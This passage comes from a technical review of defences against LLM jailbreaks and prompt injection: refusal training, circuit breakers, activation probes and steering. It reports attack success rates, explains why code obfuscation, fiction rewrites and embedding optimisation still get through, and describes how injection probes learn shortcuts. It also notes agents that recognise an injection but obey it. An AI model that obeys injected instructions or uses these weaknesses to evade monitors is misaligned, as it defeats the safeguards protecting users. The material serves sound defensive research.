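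Over ten tests (nine attacks and plain harmful requests), average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B. Neither model was trained on these attacks, though the team used some ready-made attack prompts to choose the training settings. Among attacks that use only a written prompt, PAIR succeeded most often after training, at 7.5% against Llama and 23.3% against Mistral. Refusals of ordinary user prompts rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral.

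Protection varied more with the subject of the request. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted attacks best in that category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime protected less against other harms than training on broad ones. This makes sense, since the method guards against many ways of eliciting a harmful answer, but only for the kinds of answer in its training data. They also applied the method to an agent by adding harmful tool calls to the data, and the agent then made far fewer harmful calls, even when the test forced its reply to begin with the name of a tool.

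Whether circuit breakers activate also depends on how a request is phrased. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that harmful commands reliably activated them in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while the same requests in other grammatical forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% attack success rate by optimising the vectors that enter the first layer. A chat user can't do this, but the result shows that the trained model could still produce harmful text.

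### Does Circuit Breakers ruin fluency?

Published results on the side effects appear to conflict. In the CC-Delta trial, Assogba and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers almost destroyed the fluency of three models. But Zou's team reported that Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

Assogba's team rated fluency on answers to harmful requests, where the method is supposed to break the output, while MT-Bench uses ordinary requests. Both results can therefore be right, and the low fluency score isn't evidence that the method damages the model's replies in general. The score does reflect a drawback for users, because a harmless prompt that sets off the circuit breaker may get gibberish instead of a polite refusal.

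Chua and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with Circuit Breakers and found almost no change in its maths or MMLU scores. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does report general damage, with a much lower maths score for Llama 3 after Circuit Breakers. However, the paper lists identical maths and MMLU scores for Mistral with Circuit Breakers, so the Llama 3 scores are probably a copying error.

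### Latent adversarial training

A different approach is to make the model practise refusing while something disturbs its activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps. The first looks for a disturbance δ that makes a harmful reply as likely as possible:

choose δ to minimise L(harmful reply | h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

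Here L is the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives a reply high probability. The second step keeps δ in place and changes the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway:

choose θ to minimise L(refusal | h + δ)

In effect, the first step finds the most harmful steering vector δ within a size limit ε for each prompt, and the second trains the model to resist it. In the jailbreak experiments, the team perturbed the activations at four layers at once, but only at the prompt's tokens. The training doesn't require jailbreak prompts because δ simulates their effect on the activations. An attack that moves the activations further than ε, or in a way that δ never did during training, could still succeed.

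Attack success on Llama 3 8B fell as follows. The middle column shows refusal training without any disturbance:

| Attack | Unedited | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The last column also includes disturbances to the input vectors, so the hidden layers may not account for all of the improvement. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and there were almost no new refusals of harmless requests.

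### What HARC measured

Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training don't distinguish the signal for harm from the one for refusal. In 2026, Chua's team at Microsoft and two Chinese universities published HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), which builds on the discovery that the two signals have separate directions. The team computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the same token positions that Zhao, Huang and colleagues used.

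In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers. At layer 27, successful attacks of three types had different readings:

| Prompt | Harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| DAN (persona) | High | Low |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Below zero | High |
| CodeAttack (code obfuscation) | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmless request | Near zero | Near zero |

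PAIR's harm reading was lower than that of ordinary harmless prompts at nearly every layer. The team suggests this is because PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions. PAIR's high refusal reading is harder to explain, because these attacks succeeded. Refusal evidently needs more than a high reading on this direction at one layer. The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high readings on both directions and only CodeAttack overlapped with harmless prompts.

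Chua and colleagues then looked for the same signals in the reply. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: refusals, harmful answers (obtained by ablating the refusal direction) and ordinary answers. They subtracted the average for ordinary answers from the average for harmful answers to get a harm direction for replies, and the average for harmful answers from the average for refusals to get a refusal direction.

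On these new directions, replies to DAN and PAIR had high harm readings, like those for plain harmful requests, while CodeAttack replies had moderate ones. So the harm signal often returns once the model starts writing. The team describes this as the model recognising what it is producing, but the reading might partly reflect the subject of the text written so far. In Llama's late layers, the reply direction aligned with the prompt's harm direction, which supports the team's view, but in Qwen the similarity was only 0.31.

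The refusal readings for DAN and PAIR replies were also high, which the team interprets as the refusal signal arriving too late. This is odd because the direction runs from harmful answers to refusals, so a harmful answer should score low on it. The team measured each attack at the token with the highest reading, which may have inflated the result.

### The coupling loss

HARC's training raises both signals on harmful text and lowers both on harmless text. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions. The losses are

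L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

with a margin m of 0.5. The same losses apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using the reply directions. With some invented readings, they work out like this:

| Example | p_harm | p_ref | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, both signals present | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Harmful, refusal suppressed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
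| Harmful, both suppressed | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless but faintly suspicious | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Despite the method's name, its loss has no term that links the harm signal to the refusal signal. The link forms indirectly as training changes the weights. Those changes also shift the harm and refusal directions, so the team recomputes them every 200 steps. After training, the two directions were much more alike in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama), so a prompt that raises one signal tends to raise the other.

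The objective has two remaining terms. One trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The other discourages changes to ordinary answers by penalizing the KL divergence between the trained and original models' word probabilities on harmless prompts. This term has ten times the weight of each of the others.

### Results against other defences

The team tested PAIR, persuasive rewriting, CodeAttack and DeepInception (layered fiction) on 100 harmful requests each. They call their measure the attack success rate, but it is really an average harm score. A judge model rates each reply from 1 to 5, and the team rescales the mean so that 0 is a clear refusal and 1 is full compliance. In this table, the refusal columns show the share of safe XSTest questions that each model refused, and capability is the mean of five tests:

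| Method | Llama: harm | Refusals | Capability | Qwen: harm | Refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.714 |
| Refusal training | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.647 | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.630 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.698 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.666 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.551 | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
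| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.717 |

HARC has the best balance of safety, over-refusal and capability in both models. It cut the harm score to less than a quarter of its original value, reduced refusals of safe questions and left capability unchanged. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, the over-refusal rate rose slightly in Llama (from 0.074 to 0.081) and fell in Qwen.

The comparison somewhat favors HARC, though, because its designers also ran the rival methods. They used CAST's demonstration settings and describe a refusal vector but no condition for applying it, so the CAST row may show results for steering applied to every prompt. Circuit Breakers came close to HARC on Llama but did badly on Qwen, even after HARC's designers trained it for longer and tried other layers. The cause could be either the method itself or the settings they didn't change.

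RepBend, a 2025 method by Yousefpour and colleagues, pushes activations on unsafe text as far as possible from where they were. Its loss is

L = ½‖d_safe‖² − α‖d_unsafe‖² − β cos(A) + γ KL

where each d is the change from the original activation, cos(A) pulls the activations on unsafe prompts together, and KL again protects ordinary answers. The second term keeps rewarding larger changes without limit, so the other terms have to contain it. They clearly failed to in this trial. RepBend refused every safe XSTest question in Qwen, and the model's IFEval score for following instructions fell from 0.536 to 0.004. Chua's team had to write their own version of the training code, so the original may behave better.

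An ablation shows how much of HARC's gain comes from the coupling itself. These are mean harm scores without DeepInception:

| Training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusal examples and KL | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| Adding coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| Adding coupling in the reply | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| Both (HARC) | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Ordinary refusal training with the KL term accounted for about 70% of the improvement in Llama and half in Qwen. Coupling at both positions was no better against attacks than coupling at one, but it led to the fewest refusals of safe questions.

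The method also worked on much larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the harm score over all four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and in Qwen 2.5 72B it fell from 0.523 to 0.148. Over-refusal rose in both models, most noticeably in Qwen, where it went from 0.027 to 0.148 on CoCoNot.

### Why code obfuscation still worked

HARC cut the harm score for persuasive rewriting on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.655 to 0.010, but CodeAttack's score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The measurements suggest that this is because HARC trains the model to link signs of harm to refusal. DAN prompts still produce a strong harm signal and PAIR prompts a strong refusal signal, so the link can affect how the model responds to them. CodeAttack prompts produce neither signal strongly, and their activations resemble those of harmless prompts, for which training rewards the model for keeping both signals low. After training, CodeAttack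 prompts still clustered with harmless ones.

Chua and colleagues give a slightly different reason, incorrectly claiming that the loss has almost no gradient on an activation perpendicular to both directions. Cosine similarity changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles, and the third row of the invented example has the highest loss. The problem is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts, which would have produced a large gradient.

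The harm signal in the reply helped less than expected. Coupling only in the reply gave Llama its lowest CodeAttack score of any version in the ablation, 0.220, but coupling only in the prompt worked better in Qwen. The first 32 tokens of a code answer may come too early to reveal much harm.

The four attacks are also static, because the team used existing prompts from each attack's public release and did not let PAIR adapt to the trained model. They also didn't test any attack designed with knowledge of HARC. Anyone who can retrain the weights can easily remove the defence. Retraining on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, roughly as many as it took to undo plain refusal training, while Circuit Breakers partly resisted up to about 400. The team attributes this to HARC changing only a few directions, which makes the change easier to reverse. This matters for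 models with public weights but not for those available only through a company's service.

### Training while the refusal direction is missing

If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, fine-tuning a model to refuse without that direction could prepare it for them. Xie and colleagues do this in DeepRefusal. They find one refusal direction by the usual method, then ablate it at random layers and tokens while fine-tuning the model to refuse. They select each layer with probability one half, then each token in a selected layer with probability one half, so they remove the direction at about a quarter of the positions. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must switch to a refusal.

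The training contained no CodeAttack or GCG prompts. Attack success before and after was:

| Model | CodeAttack | GCG | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1% → 0.2% | 24.0% → 2.0% | 86.8% → 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.0% → 0.0% | 34.0% → 6.0% | 30.1% → 0.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.6% → 0.0% | 46.0% → 0.0% | 17.5% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5% → 73.5% | 82.0% → 8.0% | 95.8% → 0.2% |

The DeepRefusal models' results on CodeAttack show that a model can learn to refuse obfuscated requests without seeing any in training. Llama 3 models trained with latent adversarial training and Circuit Breakers still complied with 49.2% and 45.7% of these requests, respectively. But the over-refusal tests used ordinary questions, so the DeepRefusal models might also refuse harmless tasks written in the same code template.

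Mistral is an exception. The original model answered 36.7% of plain harmful requests, far more than the others, and the team could compute its refusal direction only after some refusal training. Training without the direction may help only if the model already represents other signs of harm that it can use instead. The defence also extended to harmful requests in five other languages, including Tamil and Marathi, where attack success fell below 6% in all four models.

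The probability of ablation controls the trade-off. In Llama 3, over-refusal was 20.0% with no ablation, 28.5% at the chosen probability of 0.5, and 49.5% when the direction was always ablated. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, a larger loss than the MMLU and maths scores indicate.

### Building several refusal directions

DeepRefusal removes the same direction throughout training. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) remove a growing set, so that the model has to find new ways to refuse. The name comes from safety engineering, where a system that fails closed denies access when a part breaks. The method repeats three steps up to ten times:

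1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Ablate this direction and all the earlier ones together.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under that ablation, while a KL term keeps its ordinary answers unchanged.

Joint ablation removes everything an activation has within the space that the directions span. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors covering that space, the edit is

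h′ = h − QQᵀh

Suppose the first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Together they span the first two axes, so removing both turns the activation (2, 1, 3) into (0, 0, 3). To refuse, the model must then use the third number or a process that doesn't rely on a direction.

Coalson and Hong compared the result with other training methods on five models and six attacks. They let GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR optimise their prompts against each defended model, which is a much harder test than reusing old prompts. These are averages over the five models:

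| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Safe XSTest questions answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Refusal training after forced openings | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

Attack success is slightly lower than with latent adversarial training, but the difference could be due to chance, so the main advantage is that the model answers harmless questions more often. PAIR succeeded at most 4.0% of the time on any model. The weakest result was on Gemma 2 9B, where FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%.

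These tests are a little less independent than they look. The training data had no jailbreaks, but the team chose which training round to keep by testing all the attacks except GCG on 50 other requests. The training data also included 200 XSTest questions, and the over-refusal test used 50 different ones.

The evidence that the new directions are independent is mixed. When Coalson and Hong ablated all ten directions in Llama 3 8B, attack success rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with only one direction ablated at a time, it rose to 97%. But the last round of training teaches the model to refuse with all ten ablated, so the 1% result mostly confirms that the training worked. A fairer test is to search the finished model for a fresh refusal direction and ablate that. Attack success then reached 17.0% in Llama 3, compared with 93.0% before training, and at most 1.5% in the three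 other models tested.

Ten also overstates the number of working directions, since only the first five were clearly active on harmful prompts in Llama 3. Jailbreaks lowered the activity of all five by 10% to 58%, but none switched them all off. The directions seem to be partly redundant, leaving enough signal for the model to refuse.

The same paper includes a rare test of whether restoring a signal undoes an attack. In a Gemma 2 9B model with ordinary refusal training, FlipAttack cut activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity during the reply reduced attack success to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. This result fits the idea that the model depended on one direction, but without results for harmless prompts, the added activity may have made the model more likely to refuse any request.

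Redundancy did not reliably protect against forced openings. After fail-closed training, forced openings succeeded at most 5.5% of the time in the two Gemma models and Qwen 2.5 14B, but 83.5% to 87.5% of the time in Llama 3 8B. DeepRefusal had the same weakness in Llama 3 when Xie and colleagues trained with ablation alone, leaving out the examples that begin with harmful text. Forced openings then succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% when they used the examples without ablation. The pattern reversed for CodeAttack, which succeeded 5.2% of the time with ablation alone and 46.7% with the examples alone. Llama 3 apparently needed separate training to handle losing the refusal direction and to stop partway through a harmful answer.

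## Detecting attacks from activations and suppressing injected instructions

Steering and retraining both change how a model computes its reply. A developer can also leave the model unchanged, read its activations while it runs, and block or double-check any conversation that looks like an attack. Such a detector affects harmless requests only when it raises a false alarm.

### A probe and its threshold

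A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 on labelled attacks and close to 0 on harmless text. The developer then chooses a threshold and flags any text with p above it.

Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks. A threshold that catches 95 of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless requests produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are attacks. A stricter threshold might flag only 0.05% of the harmless requests, or about 500, but catch only 60 attacks. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe with a high AUC can still be unusable at the threshold its developer chose.

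Probes are attractive mainly because they need little compute. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds only a weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

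### Probes in Gemini and Claude

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate would affect many users.

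The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, and the older designs failed badly on long ones. The simplest design averages the probe's score over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

If 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 10, and 899,980 tokens of surrounding code each score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. The long test prompts were about this size, with harmful requests placed before, after or among whole code repositories. The table compares four ways of combining token scores with a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) prompted to classify the same text. All figures are percentages:

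| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| Learned weighted average | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 |

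Using the highest-scoring tokens solves the dilution problem, but in a very long prompt, a harmless token will often score high by chance. The team chose the ten-token window, which needs several suspicious tokens in a row. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as a story, the window probe still missed 42% of them and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. PAIR, which also rewrites requests, was among the hardest attacks for the steering defences AlphaSteer and CC-Delta.

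The paper states that one of the new probes outperforms all the language models, but in its main results Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower overall error than the probe, 2.04% against 2.50%. The evidence is stronger for combining the two in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases alone and sends those between two thresholds to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars are wide, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

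Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also uses a cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe uses activations from all the model's layers to score the conversation while the model writes its reply. Scoring the prompt and reply together matters because some attacks disguise both so that neither looks harmful alone.

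Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin with a harmless greeting, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the greeting as a sign of harm. Cunningham's team average the scores over 16 tokens and then weight each position's training loss by

weight at t ∝ e^(average score at t)

If three positions have average scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the first two as harmless without penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring position, which is the closest to a false alarm.

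Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by people whose attacks had never been used in training. Only about 1.4% succeeded, slightly more than with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two detectors' scores worked better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier shared fewer errors than two text classifiers did. Kirch and colleagues' probes had failed on unseen attacks, but they predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether a conversation was harmful. Harmfulness is closer to what Latent Guard detects, and it seems to depend less on the type of attack.

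In the finished system, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic overall. It needed 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous system, which flagged 0.073%. But a cascade of two text classifiers flagged 0.036%, so the probe's main benefit is that it saves computing power.

People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got detailed answers to most of the eight target questions, but none that worked on all eight. The system had the lowest attack success rate of the four systems the team compared, but one success in 198,000 attempts is hard to distinguish from two in 226,000 against an earlier version.

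### Do sparse features detect harm better?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested on Gemma 2 9B whether SAE features are better suited to detection than raw activations. The idea was that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so would cope better with new attacks.

They trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with four jailbreaks applied to some of the harmful requests. They tested the probes on other datasets with two new jailbreaks. The original and new data both included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request has. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature did much worse. Probes on about 20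 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse than the raw probe on the new data, though the team had expected the opposite.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation had an AUC only 0.002 below the raw probe's on familiar data but 0.048 below on new data. The reconstruction error must therefore contain some of the information that identifies harm under an unfamiliar jailbreak. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the single-feature and raw probes.

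The features did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best features separated the two classes by responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also helped the raw probe. The new jailbreaks added text around the request instead of rewriting it, so the near-perfect scores are little evidence of how well detection works on disguised requests.

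Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes also didn't help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, ordinary probes usually did better.

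However, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations when little computing power was available at run time. Which type of probe works better may therefore depend on the task and how the probe uses the features. For detecting harmful intent, a probe on raw activations still looks like the better default, and SAE features look more useful for checking what the training data might teach the probe.

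### Whose instruction is it?

A detector for indirect prompt injections has to recognise text that tries to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. It should look for who gave the instruction, not whether the instruction is harmful. It also has to separate injections from instructions meant for people. For example, an email asking people to bring a laptop to a workshop is addressed to human readers, and an agent should simply report it to the user.

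TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a change in the model's task. It reads an activation before and after the model processes the outside text and subtracts:

Δ = h(after) − h(before)

The user's request is present both times, so the subtraction removes much of its effect and leaves what the outside text added. A linear probe then learns which changes indicate a new task. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes the probe's AUC on unfamiliar data as near-perfect. But most early work of this kind used single exchanges, whereas an agent may read many files and messages before it encounters an injection.

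*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied these longer runs in eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, office, messaging and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. A probe read the activation just before each of the agent's turns and predicted whether the latest tool output contained an injection, even one the agent did not obey.

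The team trained the probes on 8 combinations of application, attack and system prompt, then tested them on 16 combinations that shared none of these. AUC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across models. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team chose each model's best layer using the same test results. Probes on two Qwen models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal seems to come from ordinary pretraining.

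Dong and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a defence called AGRI, which inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo settings, it cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3 8B and from 34.6% to 0% in Qwen3.5 27B. Even without the warning, the models' activations contained a usable signal about the injection, but the models often failed to act on it.

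### What the injection probes learned

A high AUC doesn't show which difference between attacked and clean text a probe is using. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) therefore proposes a set of controls. They studied an agent that reads web pages as screenshots, using one vision-language model and 80 recorded tasks. A probe separated steps with a malicious banner on the screenshot from clean steps with an AUC of 0.998.

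They then drew other banners on the same screenshots, with the same position, size, font and colour. One version contained gibberish, another a harmless instruction, and a third no text at all. The probe did not reliably score the malicious banner higher than the gibberish one, so it may mostly have detected that a banner was there. However, 20 test pairs are too few to rule out that the probe was moderately sensitive to the banner's meaning.

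For injections in page text and tool outputs, Li and colleagues compared the probes with a classifier that saw only four numbers about each step. The classifier scored a perfect 1.000, and the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. This comparison makes the probes look worse than they are, because one of the four numbers is how much longer the prompt is than its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A real monitor would have no clean version to compare with. They acknowledge this, and use the result only to show that a classifier can pass the test without detecting anything malicious.

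Dong and colleagues answered that larger training sets reduce the problem, since the gap between training and held-out scores narrowed as they added data. But held-out data can't reveal a shortcut that is also present in the training data. In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath used Dong's method on six open models to look for such a shortcut (*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*).

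In the standard test, the harmless examples come from the same runs as the attacks, before or after the injection arrives, so they also differ from the attacks in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only position and length. Without any access to the model, it scored 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The activation probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Dong's Qwen3 8B probe had also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. That result is harder to attribute to peculiarities of AgentDojo, but injections may well lengthen the text in those benchmarks too.

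To remove the shortcut, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with three harmless versions of the same moment. A clean twin has no injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. The third version contains an ordinary instruction to a human reader. They also trained a new probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its harmless examples. The table gives the median percentage flagged over the six models:

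| Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar applications* | | | | |
| Dong's method | 80 | 98 | 90 | 79 |
| New classifier, same data | 59 | 95 | 81 | 91 |
| New classifier, matched data | 17 | 11 | 33 | 95 |
| *New applications* | | | | |
| Dong's method | 70 | 94 | 82 | 80 |
| New classifier, same data | 39 | 81 | 58 | 69 |
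| New classifier, matched data | 6 | 10 | 15 | 82 |

The harmless columns use the default threshold of 0.5. The last column covers attacks that the agent obeyed and uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

The second and third rows differ only in their training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of that data. In familiar applications, matched examples cut false alarms from 41–80% to 4–27% on clean twins, depending on the model, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on look-alikes. Both kinds of example were necessary, since adding only clean twins left 89% of look-alikes flagged and adding only look-alikes left 37% of clean twins flagged.

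The older probes had also learned to distinguish injections from clean text to some extent. They ranked an attack above its clean counterpart with a median AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the classifier given only position and length. Training on the matched data raised the median AUC to 0.98 in familiar applications.

The matched probe's advantage is much less clear at a strict threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of a new application's own traffic, Dong's method caught 87% of successful attacks and the matched probe caught only 74%, with a similar number of false alarms. At such a threshold, most clean twins score too low to be flagged by any of the probes. The shortcut does the most harm at the default threshold, where Dong's method would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs in familiar applications to a second check, compared with 74,000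 for the matched probe.

In new applications, the matched probe flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting at the default threshold, compared with 95% for Dong's method. Its training data included look-alikes of only one attack template, and it still flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two others. Some of its success in familiar applications may come from detecting the attacker's bank account or email address, which AgentDojo reuses.

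A filter that counts words in the tool output separated attacks from their clean twins about as well as the matched probe did. But with a threshold set in the training applications, the filter caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 82% for the probe. This matters because a company can't collect attacks for every product in advance. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

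### Presence or success

A monitor could look for any injection or only for one that is taking control of the agent. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five internal signals on 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts in a common format. They calculated a separate AUC for injections that the model obeyed and for those it resisted:

| Signal | Qwen: obeyed | Qwen: resisted | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: resisted |
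|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of attention to the user's instruction (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong's exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Outside text represented like a system message (Role Confusion) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concepts the model is ready to put into words (J-lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Probe for injected text at the last prompt token (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

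Attention Tracker was best at detecting injections that worked, probably because a model has to use the injected text to follow it, while PIShield was best at detecting those that failed. If a model represents an injection distinctly enough to resist it, the injection may also be easier for a probe to detect, which would explain why PIShield did worse on the dangerous injections that worked.

The wording of the attacks may explain part of the difference. Gupta and Tembey revised some failed attacks until they succeeded, then used the revised versions in place of the originals. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so the successful and failed attacks differ in more than their outcome. Gupta and Tembey also adapted all five methods to their own format. Dong's probe had an overall AUC of only 0.683 on Gemma in this set-up, far below its scores on AgentDojo, so these rankings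 may not hold for real agents.

Recognising an injection doesn't reliably stop an agent from obeying it. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong's analysis of 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3 8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly mentioned the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. A defence that edits the decision to obey wouldn't rely on the agent to act on a risk it has recognised.

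### Steering an agent away from injected instructions

CounterSteer, a defence published by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft in September 2026, subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of every token in a tool's output while the model reads it. It doesn't edit the activations for the user's message or the agent's words. The defence requires the start and end positions of the tool output, but it can be applied without checking whether the output contains an injection.

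To find the direction, Russinovich ran each model on many versions of the same tasks with instructions embedded in the data. The instructions varied in how much authority they claimed, from none to an explicit claim to override everything else. Their voice and the action they requested also varied, as did whether the user had told the agent to follow the document. Russinovich averaged the activations over the injected text and removed the differences due to topic and requested action. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for injections the model followed and those for injections it resisted.

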